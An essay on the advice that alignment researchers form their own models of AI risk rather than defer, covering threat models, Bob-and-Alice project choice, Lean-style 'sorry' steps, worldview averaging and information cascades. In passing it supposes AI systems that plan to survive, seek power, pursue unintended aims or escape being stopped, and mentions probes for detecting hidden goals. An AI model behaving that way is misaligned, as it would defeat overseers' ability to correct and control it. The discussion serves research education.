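# Why alignment researchers are said to need their own models of AI risk

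## What it means to have one's own model of AI risk

AI alignment research aims to build AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in the field, gave roughly that definition on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He called the property "intent alignment" and noted that AI could also go badly in other ways. Many alignment researchers chose the work because they think a failure could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. People who want to join them are often advised to work out for themselves how AI could cause such a catastrophe and what would prevent it, rather than simply adopt the beliefs of senior researchers.

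Alignment researchers phrase this advice as "form an inside view". Forecasters use "inside view" to mean something quite different, so "own model" is less likely to be misunderstood.

### From a threat to a day's work

A threat model is a specific account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. The *Threat models* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, defines it more loosely as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Rohin Shah's talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, given while he was at the AI company DeepMind, splits the story into two parts. A development model describes how people develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, which Shah uses loosely for any powerful AI system), and a risk model describes how AGI then leads to catastrophe.

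Shah thinks researchers need both parts. One of his examples is the picture of AGI as a utility maximizer, a system that always picks the action scoring highest on some goal, and that therefore plans to survive and to gain power and resources. Researchers can easily derive remedies from this picture, such as building systems that maximize less hard or having them learn the right goal from human behaviour. But without an account of how anyone would come to build such a system, they can't judge how likely the danger is. Another example is the idea that language models will grow into AGI. Shah finds this idea plausible, but nobody can derive a remedy from it without an account of what goes wrong.

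Shah's own threat model is meant to supply both. In it, developers train neural networks on many different tasks, and the networks develop general skills. Then the world changes (his example is a pandemic). The system uses its general reasoning to adapt and still has a large effect on the world, but it no longer does what people want. Shah calls this bad generalization. One remedy he lists is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which researchers could use to check that the network has learned the right concepts.

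Interpretability is a large area, and people work in it through research agendas, which are connected programmes of problems and methods usually set by one researcher or team. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists an agenda named "pragmatic interpretability". Its followers apply light tools to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier used to detect signs of a feature in the network's internal activity. The agenda's theory of change is the chain of steps by which its followers expect the work to reduce the risk. They expect researchers who practise on concrete problems to quickly produce monitoring and control tools that help with real safety problems, such as detecting hidden goals.

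Suppose a newcomer spends a month training one probe. The threat is bad generalization, the remedy is a monitor that catches it early, the agenda is pragmatic interpretability, and the month's work is the probe. The theory of change explains how that work is supposed to reduce the threat. If networks can generalize badly without leaving any trace that a probe could detect, the month's work does nothing about this threat, however good the probe is.

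The newcomer probably didn't choose the question. *FAQ* (Shah, 2021) distinguishes research leads, who set a project's questions, from research helpers (also called research contributors), who work on those questions.

### Own models and deference

To have one's own model of AI risk is to have an account of how AI could cause catastrophe and what would prevent it, and to be able to explain, question and extend that account without appealing to who believes it. Deference, by contrast, is believing or doing something mainly because a trusted person believes or recommends it.

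The contrast comes from Neel Nanda's 2022 essay *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, written when he was an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He describes an inside view, roughly, as a clear argument that starts from reasonable beliefs about the world and reaches a conclusion such as "working on AI safety is important" without relying on other people. A follow-up question usually shows whether someone has an inside view or has adopted another person's conclusion. For example, someone who tells Shah's story could be asked what would happen if the world changed slowly over ten years instead of suddenly. A person with their own model can work out an answer, perhaps a wrong one, while a person who has only adopted Shah's conclusion has to ask him.

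A person can also know one research area in depth, including which methods fail and why, without having a worked-out view of AI risk as a whole. This knowledge is a domain model, and it tends to come with research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. People sometimes call a domain model an inside view too, which is confusing. Nanda separates it from the question of whether an agenda is ultimately useful, because in some areas of AI safety a person can do good research without making catastrophe any less likely.

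The term "inside view" has an older meaning in forecasting. Someone who takes the inside view predicts from the details of the case at hand, while someone who takes the outside view uses the base rate, meaning how similar cases turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed the inside view for overly optimistic forecasts. Their example is a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel in 1976. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took about eight years.

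So the inside view is a bad habit in forecasting but something to work towards in alignment, a clash Nanda warns his readers about. The two distinctions are independent. A researcher with their own model can use base rates as part of it, and a person who repeats a base rate only because a respected forecaster picked it is deferring. The *Inside vs. outside view* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists still more senses, along with a proposal to drop both terms.

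People can have their own model and still take other people's views into account. The EA Forum page *Independent impression* uses that term for the belief a person forms without deferring to anyone, and contrasts it with the all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to other people's opinions. According to the EA Forum history of the idea, Gregory Lewis, who has written in defence of deferring more, drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments, but not on the mere fact that they hold their opinions.

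Shah once gave an estimate based on his own reasoning, before taking other researchers' opinions into account. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a very roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even with no further effort from those who worry about the long-term future. Such an estimate can differ from the one a researcher acts on. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads her to a 10% chance of catastrophe, while a colleague she considers an equally good judge estimates 30%. If she averages the two, her all-things-considered estimate is 20%. She can plan her career around the 20% and still say "10%" when asked what her own reasoning implies. Nanda similarly tries hard to form his own views, then defers a good deal when he makes big decisions.

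Researchers can do assigned work without adopting the beliefs behind it. A contributor may think probes are the wrong tool, say so, and train the probe anyway because the lead decides what the team does. Large projects would be hard to run without people willing to do this. If she comes to believe that probes are the best tool because the lead impresses her, she has deferred in belief, whether or not she was assigned any work. The two are easy to confuse in practice because the lead often does know more, and because an assumption that a team works under for a year can turn into a belief that nobody remembers adopting.

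### Zooming in

Nanda's method for building one's own model is to break a broad claim into smaller claims, then break those up too. In the slides for his talk *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, he calls this "zooming in" and starts from the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) from AGI. The four sub-claims below and the breakdown of the first are his. The other breakdowns are illustrations in the same style, and the last column marks where a researcher with a machine-learning background would typically still be taking someone else's word.

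| Sub-claim | One level further down | Still on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably arrive within 50 years | A good enough language model would have human-level intelligence; current techniques keep improving with more computing power and data; there will be enough computing power by 2070 | Forecasts of chip production and investment |
| By default, AGI would want to do something catastrophic | AGI will have goals; training will often produce the wrong ones; most goals give a system reason to seek power | That training produces systems with goals of their own; that such systems would seek power |
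| If it wanted to, it would probably succeed | It could get hold of money, computers or weapons; people would fail to notice or to stop it in time | Judgements about computer security, biology and politics |
| People can do something today to lower the risk | Methods that work on today's systems will carry over to later ones; AI companies will use them | Senior researchers' opinions of the main agendas; other people's reading of the companies |

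The fifty-year horizon dates from the early 2020s and is now outdated. *Week 4*, the threat-models session of an introductory course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ends with a scenario that covers the next few years.

Each of these claims is a matter of probability and can be disputed separately. Nanda lists several objections to the second: nobody has an economic incentive to build a dangerous system, smaller accidents will give warning, alignment will turn out to be easy, and AGI won't be the kind of thing that wants anything. An objection like the one about warnings is useful even to someone who rejects it, because it shows that the argument also assumes people will miss the warnings or fail to act on them.

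A researcher could keep splitting claims into smaller ones for years without finishing. Nanda's own views began as something like "AGI seems scary because intelligence is important and smart people think this matters". He later had a far more detailed account, in which training adjusts a network until it scores well, the resulting network may pursue an aim of its own that its developers didn't intend, and it might then have reason to seek power. He lists four claims in this account that he still largely took on trust: that AGI will come at all, that it will come through deep learning (the training of large neural networks), that networks with aims of their own are a real phenomenon, and that they would have a reason to seek power.

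Shah is in the same position. He thinks he has his own model of one well-known method for predicting when AGI will arrive, which estimates the computing power needed by comparison with the brain. But he hasn't examined the data behind Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips, and relies on others for that part. He also agrees with Nanda that nobody forms a model without deferring to others at all. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)* points out that the date of AGI alone depends on economics, hardware, international relations, finance, deep learning and politics. It's hard to think of anyone expert in all six.

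The difference between having one's own model and deferring is therefore one of degree. Nanda caricatures the two ends of the scale as someone who understands every step from first principles and someone who thinks AI safety matters because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, says so. Some forms of deference are also better than others. The LessWrong post *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* contrasts blind deferring with "mindful" deferring, which takes a good deal of thought about the subject. Someone who can say whom she trusts on each entry in the table's third column, and why, is already well along the scale toward having her own model.

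### Who gives the advice

No single person seems to have started the idea that alignment researchers need their own models. Nanda encountered it around 2020, as he was entering the field, and he connects it with a general feeling in the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, that inside views are good and deferring is bad. He took the message so seriously that he almost gave up on joining the field. Career guides give a gentler version. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, from 2022, suggests that readers form their own view of what is best for them to do and treat the guide as one input. The guide also acknowledges copying material directly from Shah, Nanda and five other people, so some of the encouragement to think independently came with advice from a small group.

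AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site for newcomers, calls forming one's own views "the standard advice" in *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, and extends it beyond researchers to policymakers, grantmakers and anyone else who makes strategic decisions about AI risk. Courses tend to ask for less. Without having to decide whether the arguments are right, MIT students are expected to explain why a very capable system need not have good values and why many different goals would lead a system to protect itself and gather resources, and to connect technical failures with large-scale harm.

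Researchers have this habit in conversation too. In 2022, Nanda often asked other researchers why, concretely, their work reduced existential risk. Three years later, speaking to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that safety people love asking how work will concretely lead to good outcomes, and that predicting the future is pretty hard.

People who give this advice offer four main reasons. A researcher with her own model can choose problems that bear on the risk and avoid working for years on ones that don't. She can notice when the agenda she works on has stopped making sense. She is more likely to have original ideas, including some that senior people have missed. And a field full of such researchers is less likely to settle on a few unexamined hypotheses through an information cascade, in which people copy those before them and their agreement adds no new evidence. Nanda also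 finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, and in his own case he ranks this reason above the others.

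## The case that research goes wrong without a model of one's own

Much of the argument about deference is over who is more likely to be right, and newcomers do badly by that measure. Nanda (2022), in *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, describes two crude rules for answering any question about alignment. One is to take the majority vote of five respected alignment researchers, and the other is to pick one of the five at random and adopt that person's view. Nanda predicts that these rules would be more accurate than the vast majority of people's own models.

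Shah replied that Nanda had left out the main reason to form a model, which is that it improves research. Researchers try to find out things nobody knows yet, and Shah thought they need a detailed model to do that, even if they would lose most bets against more senior researchers. Nanda agreed that he had undersold this point for people who want to lead research. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, where he had often seen a strong push for inside views too.

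### Alice and Bob

Shah makes his case with a story about Alice, an expert in AI alignment, and Bob, who wants to get into the field and trusts her judgment. Bob asks her what would be most valuable to work on, and she says it's probably the robustness of neural networks.

Alice hopefully has a detailed model of how alignment could fail and a sketch of possible solutions, one group of which looks better to her than the rest. Bob asked a short question, so she answered with the closest word she had. But "robustness" can mean many things. Bob might spend a year stopping image classifiers from mislabeling slightly altered photographs, when Alice meant that a system should keep trying to do what people want after the world has changed, though Shah doesn't say which kind she had in mind. He argues that Alice weighed many considerations Bob has never heard of, so Bob will probably improve some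 kind of robustness that is useless for alignment.

Shah therefore wants Bob to work out, to his own satisfaction, how solving robustness would make an AI catastrophe meaningfully less likely before he starts a project. Bob should use Alice's advice to decide what to think about rather than what to believe.

Suppose Bob does this and ends up disagreeing with her. He now favours impact regularization, which means penalizing an AI system for having large effects on the world. Alice has more experience, and Shah says that if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on her. But Bob has to choose a project. Shah gives him perhaps a 1% chance of valuable progress on robustness, because he doesn't share Alice's reasons for it, and perhaps a 50% chance on impact regularization. Multiplying each chance by the value of success, robustness comes out ahead only if

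0.01 × (value of progress on robustness) > 0.50 × (value of progress on impact regularization).

Progress on robustness would have to be worth more than 50 times as much. Shah thinks it probably isn't, so Bob should follow his own model.

Bob doesn't have to think he is a better judge than Alice. Even if he were certain that robustness matters ten times as much as impact regularization, working on the topic he understands would still be five times as valuable.

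### How far the result rests on the numbers

Shah made up both percentages, and he puts "perhaps" in front of each. Only their ratio affects the choice, and it's easy to try other values.

| Chance of progress on the borrowed topic | Chance of progress on the topic Bob understands | How many times as valuable the borrowed topic must be to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 5% | 50% | 10 |
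| 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 |

The top row gives Shah's figures. A 50% chance of valuable progress looks generous for a newcomer's first independent project. The 1% describes someone who got only one word from Alice, and a few long conversations with her might raise it a good deal. Neither Shah nor Nanda offers any measurements. In the lower rows, the required advantage is small enough that a good adviser might well provide it.

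A factor of 50 is also less extreme than it sounds, because if most ideas in alignment turn out to be useless, the best topic could easily be worth 50 times as much as a typical one. Suppose Alice thinks impact regularization can't prevent a catastrophe at all, perhaps because developers would switch the penalty off as soon as it got in their way. Bob thinks it's either as valuable as robustness or worth nothing, but he isn't sure which. With Shah's percentages, he should work on it as long as he sees more than a 2% chance that it's valuable. If his chance of progress on robustness is 10% instead of 1%, he needs to see more than a 20% chance, which is hard to justify when Alice, whom he considers the better judge, says it's worthless.

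Shah calls the debate about who reaches correct conclusions mostly irrelevant to doing good research, which seems too strong. Bob's accuracy still matters because it determines how much his progress is likely to be worth. But Shah's example shows that a modest advantage in accuracy can't make up for a very large disadvantage in understanding.

Bob's model also takes time to build. Shah says he formed his own by locking himself in his room for months and thinking about safety, and by reading and talking to other junior graduate students. Only after the story does Shah mention that Bob could instead carry out Alice's agenda with her as his mentor, which would probably do more direct good than either project.

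The story therefore fits people who choose their projects alone. Shah says he can't immediately think of anyone who has done great independent safety research without their own model, except perhaps people who forecast when AGI will arrive, and he says they do have a domain model. This is one well-placed person's recollection, but it's almost the only direct evidence on the claim in the exchange.

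A newcomer who takes up a senior researcher's whole agenda has much more to go on than Bob did. The Circuits interpretability programme, for example, which tries to trace which groups of neurons in a network carry out which computation, comes with methods and open problems. But a newcomer who can't explain how the agenda would help with alignment as a whole doesn't know what constraints a solution has to meet. Some people who advise newcomers call this a common trap. They recommend attempting the entire alignment problem, probably badly, and seeing which obstacles keep coming back.

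### Conclusions without their reasons

*Dangers of deference* (2022), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on what he considers the hard part of alignment, argues more generally that someone who borrows an opinion doesn't get the detailed thinking that produced it. They therefore can't use the opinion well to decide what to do, and can't revise it correctly when new evidence comes in.

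Suppose Alice recommended robustness research because she expected networks to fail in unfamiliar situations, and someone then shows that larger networks fail there much less often. Alice can judge how much this weakens her case. Bob, who knows only that she recommended robustness, can't tell whether the result makes his project more promising or pointless.

Bob could ask Alice, as patients ask their doctor about a prescription and mostly do fine. This works if Alice is easy to reach and has seen the evidence. It works less well for Bob's own experiments, because he sees the results first and has to decide which are worth her time. To decide that, he needs to know some of her reasons.

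Benson-Tilsen also points out that people often adopt beliefs the expert doesn't hold, because they guess at the beliefs behind what the expert does. A research lead might assign a probe because it makes a good first project or because a funder asked for one, and the contributor might conclude that the lead thinks probes are the best tool available.

When readers asked him to explain, Benson-Tilsen compared this to the history of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released. The phlogiston theory and its rival both predicted that a fire in a closed space would go out, so everyday experience couldn't show which was right. Chemists had to work out further implications until one theory became more and more complicated. Someone who guesses at an expert's beliefs from the expert's behaviour tends to avoid this work, because rethinking an assumption would mean contradicting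 what the expert seems to believe.

He also claims that people who defer look for less information because they are going to defer anyway. He gives no evidence for this, and it doesn't seem to fit the mindful deferring that *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* recommends.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that deferring often makes sense, because other people know more about many things and because specialization and coordination are valuable. One reader suggested deferring to others about what is worth investigating. When someone he trusts is confident of something surprising, he makes a note to look into whatever that person looked into, but doesn't change his own beliefs yet. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a better thing to defer about. Shah wants Bob to treat Alice's advice in nearly the same way.

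### Marking the steps taken on trust

Nobody can recover the reasons behind every belief. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) proposes the more modest goal of keeping track of which reasons are missing.

Shlegeris, who later helped found the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, begins with his own mistake. The argument that first convinced him to care about AI safety was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and it isn't clear how to choose a good goal for one, so trying to figure that out might be valuable. Years later he could see three objections it skips. AI systems might gain power gradually, so that people would live with systems as capable as dozens of humans before any system matched humanity as a whole. Something else might transform the world first, such as nanotechnology or a totalitarian state with powerful new technology.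 And it might be too early to do useful technical work, since no one yet knows how AGI will be built.

He thinks all three objections have good answers, and ten years later he still accepted the conclusion. Believing the argument straight away worked out well in his case, and he doesn't criticize himself for it. He regrets thinking he had a complete argument when he only had a sketch. People who make this mistake may repeat an argument where it isn't relevant, or fail to notice when an objection ought to change their minds.

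His remedy comes from proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. In one called Lean, a mathematician can write "sorry" for a step they haven't yet proved. Lean then treats the step as proved and checks the rest of the proof. The mathematician might begin with a single "sorry" for the entire theorem, split it into three smaller ones, and replace them one at a time with real proofs.

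Bob could write out the case for his robustness project in the same style:

1. Networks will meet situations unlike the ones they trained on. (Bob has seen this in experiments.)
2. A capable system could then keep its skills but use them for the wrong ends. (Sorry: Alice says so.)
3. Methods that prevent this in small networks will also work in large ones. (Sorry: Bob hasn't checked.)
4. AI companies will use these methods. (Sorry: Bob is guessing.)

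If he reads that a promising method stops working in larger networks, he can see that this casts doubt on the third step. If Alice changes her mind about the second step, he knows he should probably stop and ask her why.

Shlegeris is happy for people to leave a "sorry" in place. Someone who writes "because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is a philosopher and the author of an influential book on superintelligence) can keep the same belief, but now knows what kind of news should change her mind. He wants people to feel free to act on arguments they haven't fully checked, and to say that a step confuses them without anyone taking it as a challenge to the conclusion.

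The comparison with Lean has limits. Lean checks how the steps fit together, but nobody does that for Bob. An assumption he never wrote down also won't have a "sorry" next to it, though Shlegeris thinks people benefit most from discovering such assumptions. Shah adds that beginners struggle to find the right steps and that their early attempts will be bad. Even Shah and Shlegeris break down the case for working on AI safety differently. Shlegeris prefers to rest real-world conclusions on many separate arguments instead of one long chain, so he often changes his mind about a single argument while his larger beliefs change only gradually.

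Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how their project, if it went as well as possible, would make powerful AI systems easier to align. The researcher hadn't really thought about it. Shlegeris believes that not thinking about this makes people's work less useful, though he doesn't say how that project turned out.

### Questions nobody has answered yet

Copying someone else's opinion works only for questions they have already answered. Bob can copy Alice's opinion on whether robustness matters, but by the second week of his project he will face questions she has never considered.

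Most of these questions are small. For example, the newcomer training a probe to detect bad generalization has to decide what data to test it on. If she is worried about a network that behaves well until the world changes, she should test the probe on situations unlike its training data, and a high average score on familiar examples should not reassure her much. She can work this out from the threat model without asking anyone. Someone who knows only that senior researchers like probes may well report the average score without testing further.

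For many daily decisions, though, a model of one's own research area is enough. A good interpretability researcher learns from experience that probes can fail on unfamiliar data, whatever she believes about human extinction. In his reply to Nanda, Shah agrees that people who have settled on interpretability should concentrate on understanding it. He also thinks it's reasonable to pick an area on someone else's advice and build a model of that area only. But he thinks choosing what to work on is an important decision, and that a broader model helps with it.

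Benson-Tilsen thinks researchers have much less to copy. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he assumes that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done and that no one is close to knowing how to look for a solution. He tells newcomers that they can't even read about what the problems are, because the field has failed to state them well.

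He advises people to assume that they already defer to others on many important questions, find out which ones, and gradually begin to doubt and investigate. Background assumptions deserve the most care because they determine what a person studies, and people often leave them unexamined for years. For practice, he recommends inventing a complete proposal for a safe and useful AGI and then finding the fundamental reason it can't work. He suggests that a beginner break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two more and break those. He prefers complete proposals because people who work only on components never learn to spot a "shell game", in which a proposal moves the difficulty to a part that nobody is looking at.

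He has no patience for shallow scepticism. Some newcomers ask "alignment to what?" because it's the easiest assumption to question, and so avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them. He wants people to study what others have learned and build on it, while still doubting its assumptions.

Benson-Tilsen warns that his advice isn't a consensus view and comes without evidence, and that he doesn't know how well his own mentoring has worked. He also means it for few people, since he doesn't especially think his readers should attempt the problem at all. How far to follow it depends on whether he is right about the state of the field. If much of the remaining work is putting known ideas into practice, people can get much further by copying. Shah told Wiblin in a 2026 interview that the bottleneck on his Google DeepMind team had shifted from finding the ideal approach to getting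 obviously useful things adopted inside a complicated organisation.

### Working on what one doesn't believe in

Nanda's strongest personal reason for having his own model was that he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in. Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks, in *Dangers of deference*, that acting on a borrowed opinion is discouraging because part of the person can't see why the action is good.

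This is surely true of some people, but what keeps them going is conviction, which people can also get from someone they trust. Plenty of students work very hard on a supervisor's idea because they admire the supervisor. The argument is strongest for people like Nanda, for whom trust doesn't seem to be enough, and it gives everyone else little reason to build a model. Trying to build one discourages some people. It nearly drove Nanda out of the field, and he now tells anyone who finds it very stressful to forget about it and do something else.

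A researcher who needs to believe in her work has a reason not to examine it closely. *Abstract advice* tells researchers to notice when they are secretly hoping an idea is good because it would bring them collaborators, recognition or funding. Benson-Tilsen would rather a researcher admit that she doesn't want to make the sacrifices needed to work on the hardest problems than take a related job and convince herself that it addresses them.

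### What a half-trusted plan is worth

People who have their own model and also respect other people's opinions need a way to act on both. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) argues that they usually combine the two too early, by averaging individual beliefs before working out what course of action each view supports. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a numerical example the following year in an online discussion with the economist Philip Trammell.

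Someone thinks her novel plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. She gives both views equal weight. If she averages the probabilities and the payoffs separately, she gets a 50% chance of $550, so the plan is worth $275. Ngo says this is a mistake, and that she should first work out what the plan is worth on each view, which is $900 on hers and $10 on the experts', and then average those to get $455.

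Ngo concluded that deferring on probabilities doesn't make sense as a concept. Someone who defies a consensus is more likely to be wrong but creates more value if she is right, and averaging probability and value separately loses the connection between them.

Trammell answered that ordinary probability can handle such connections. Suppose something is sticking out of the ground, and it's either a box of treasure or a huge boulder. Digging it up is more likely to succeed if it's treasure, and is only worth anything in that case. So the digger multiplies the chance that it's treasure by the chance of getting it out if it is, and by its value. Both probabilities can be all-things-considered ones.

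The same method works for Ngo's plan if we multiply each view's probability by that view's own payoff. The woman's view has a one-half chance of being right, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × $1,000 = $450. The experts' view has the same chance and contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $5. The total is $455, the same figure Ngo got.

The careless calculation was right that the overall chance of success is 50%, but wrong to use $550 as the average payoff from success. Of those 50 percentage points, 45 come from the case in which her view is right. So if the plan succeeds, there is a 90% chance that it pays $1,000 and a 10% chance that it pays $100, for an average of 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. With a 50% chance of success, the plan's expected payoff is $455.

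So the example is a good argument against careless averaging but doesn't count against deference. In his 2022 essay, Ngo had already considered the reply that a more careful person would combine only the final expected values. He answered that people mostly use the careless version, and that views with different values may have no common unit to average in.

Careless averaging can also make a plan look too good. In another of his examples, an applicant will probably get into MIT and regret going on one view, while on another she has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Averaging her chances and the value of going separately gives her a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, which makes applying look better than it does on either view.

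The weight given to the experts can matter more than the method of averaging. If there are five experts and each counts as much as the planner, the careful calculation gives ($900 + 5 × $10) / 6, or about $158. With 99 experts, it gives about $19. A badly outnumbered independent thinker will almost never act on her own view, however carefully she averages, unless the experts got their opinions from one another and shouldn't count separately. Ngo thinks most people find this conclusion counterintuitive, though he notes that Gregory Lewis accepts it.

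Another participant in the 2023 discussion doubted that defying a consensus usually brings greater rewards than following it. A pilot who tries a landing that 99% of pilots consider unreasonable may gain very little if it works and lose the plane if it doesn't. Failure in research usually does less damage, since it may waste only a year, but being unpopular doesn't make an idea valuable.

Ngo proposes letting each view recommend a course of action and then dividing time or money among the recommendations, a bit like parties in a parliament. A contributor might spend four days a week on her lead's project and one on her own idea. Ngo would give extra weight to people's own views because they know how to apply them, while someone else's view can be reasonable and still give them no usable advice, as with Alice's answer to Bob. Ngo admits that advice is harder to judge than predictions, because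 people follow so little of the advice they get. Bob, for example, may try only one or two of Alice's suggestions in his first few years.

In the LessWrong comments on *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, a reader objected that Ngo was treating other people's views as sealed boxes when it is best to examine the reasoning inside them. Yudkowsky, for example, might make few definite predictions but still hold that alignment would be easy only if certain conditions were all met at once, and that they can't be. The reader thought a single constraint like this was simpler and more useful than a list of Yudkowsky's forecasts. If it conflicts with someone else's model and nobody can say which is wrong, the honest position is to admit that. Ngo agreed that examining the reasoning works better when people can do it, but said he was asking what to do when they can't. Bob probably can, by asking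 Alice what a robustness method would have to do before she thought it made a catastrophe less likely.

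## The case that the field needs people who reach their views separately

In the last of Ngo's calculations, 99 experts outweigh a single planner. But if 98 of them took their opinion from the other one, the planner really disagrees with only one person. So Bob has a reason to form his own model even if Alice's is better, because his gives everyone else new evidence.

People who make this argument usually add that separate thinking keeps researchers from all working on the same agenda. That is a different argument, and spreading researchers across agendas requires much less independent thinking than they tend to assume.

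### How a crowd can rest on two people's evidence

Suppose alignment researchers choose, one after another, whether to back interpretability or a rival agenda. One agenda is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each researcher investigates privately and reaches a verdict with a 70% chance of being right. They can see what earlier researchers chose, but not why.

Ann chooses first and follows her own verdict, so Ben can work out her verdict from her choice. If his agrees, he chooses the same agenda. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can suppose that he follows his own. Cara chooses third. If Ann and Ben chose differently, their verdicts cancel out and Cara is in the position Ann was in. But if both chose interpretability and Cara's verdict favours the rival, she has two verdicts against one. Interpretability then has a 70% chance of being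 the better agenda, so she should choose it. She would have chosen it whatever her own verdict was, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person faces the same evidence Cara faced, and so does everyone after.

This is an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch worked out the theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), and the economist Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model. Each person in the story makes the best choice available to them, and nobody is lazy or keen to conform.

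The chance of a wrong cascade is easy to calculate. Ann and Ben are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they split, and the next pair starts afresh. Sooner or later some pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong agenda is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%.

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. Ben therefore sometimes copies Ann against his own verdict, and because Cara can't tell whether he did, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%.

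Now suppose 101 researchers, each no better informed than Ann, write down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and the majority decides. The majority will be wrong about once in 77,000 tries. In the cascade, the agreement of all 101 provides only as much evidence as the two verdicts that started it.

Independent models can help a field even when each is less accurate than an expert's. If nine people judge a question independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right slightly more than 90% of the time, which matches an expert with 90% accuracy.

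The calculation assumes that people's mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely in a field whose members read the same forum posts. If the standard reading list leads everyone to the wrong answer on one question in ten, the majority can be right at most 90% of the time, however many people vote.

In *Dangers of deference*, Benson-Tilsen warns that a group of people who defer will count the same evidence several times. He expects this to get worse when people choose whom to trust based on whom others already trust.

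### Having a view and acting on it

If Cara refuses to join the cascade, people who come later will benefit, but she is less likely to be right herself. Anyone in her position who follows the pair ahead is right 84% of the time, compared with 70% for anyone who always follows their own verdict. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, therefore treat cascades as a cooperation problem about knowledge. They are sceptical of real-world stories in which irrational individuals form a rational group.

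She can cooperate more easily by backing interpretability and telling people that her own judgment went against it. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a world in which people see only earlier choices with one in which they also see the private evidence behind them. When people can see the evidence, a long enough run of contrary judgments eventually changes what they do. So the field mostly needs people to form an independent impression and report it, even if they act on their all-things-considered view. But everyone can see that someone has accepted a job or a grant, usually without learning of that person's doubts.

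It also matters who speaks first, and a group can be more accurate when its first speaker is slightly less reliable. Suppose Ann speaks first and is right 71% of the time, while everyone else is right 70% of the time. Ben, who speaks next, should copy her even when he disagrees, as should everyone after him, which gives the group Ann's 29% chance of error. If Ann is right only 69% of the time, Ben follows his own judgment when they disagree, later people learn something from him, and the group's chance of error falls to about 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed people should ideally go last, but find it hard to see how that would happen by itself. A research lead can arrange it in a meeting by asking everyone else to write down their views before she gives hers.

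Cascades break easily. One published result as strong as one person's verdict is enough to make the people after Cara use their own judgment again. In one of the paper's simulations, people's private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the 1,000th person is in the correct cascade about 81% of the time. That rises to 86% with an average of one public result per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten.

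A wrong consensus should last longest on questions with the least public evidence. Researchers get plenty of evidence about whether a probe detects what it was trained to detect, but much less about whether probes would help prevent a catastrophe caused by a system nobody has built yet. Many choices between research agendas depend on questions like the second.

### What agreement between experts is worth

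In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), Dellsén tried to prove in general that experts' agreement is better evidence when they judge separately. He calls an expert autonomous to the extent that other experts' acceptance of a claim doesn't directly influence her own.

His proof compares two groups of experts. Each expert in one group is as likely to accept a given claim as their counterpart in the other, and the two groups are equally likely to reach agreement on the claim if it's true. The experts in the less autonomous group influence one another, so they agree more often overall. Since they don't agree more often when the claim is true, all their extra agreement must occur when it's false, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the claim.

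Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts Dellsén's algebra but objects to the assumption about true claims. Dellsén could just as well have assumed that the groups are equally likely to agree on false claims, which would have reversed the result.

For example, two experts might each accept true claims 70% of the time and false claims 30% of the time, and be judging a claim that is as likely to be true as false.

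| How the two experts reach their views | Both accept it if true | Both accept it if false | Chance it's true if both accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge separately | 49% | 9% | 84% |
| One copies the other | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| They pass on sound arguments but not mistakes | 70% | 9% | 89% |

Copying is worse than judging separately, as Dellsén would expect, but the pair who influence each other only for the better do best. Which kind of influence a real group has depends on how its members argue, so we can't determine it from a formula about independence.

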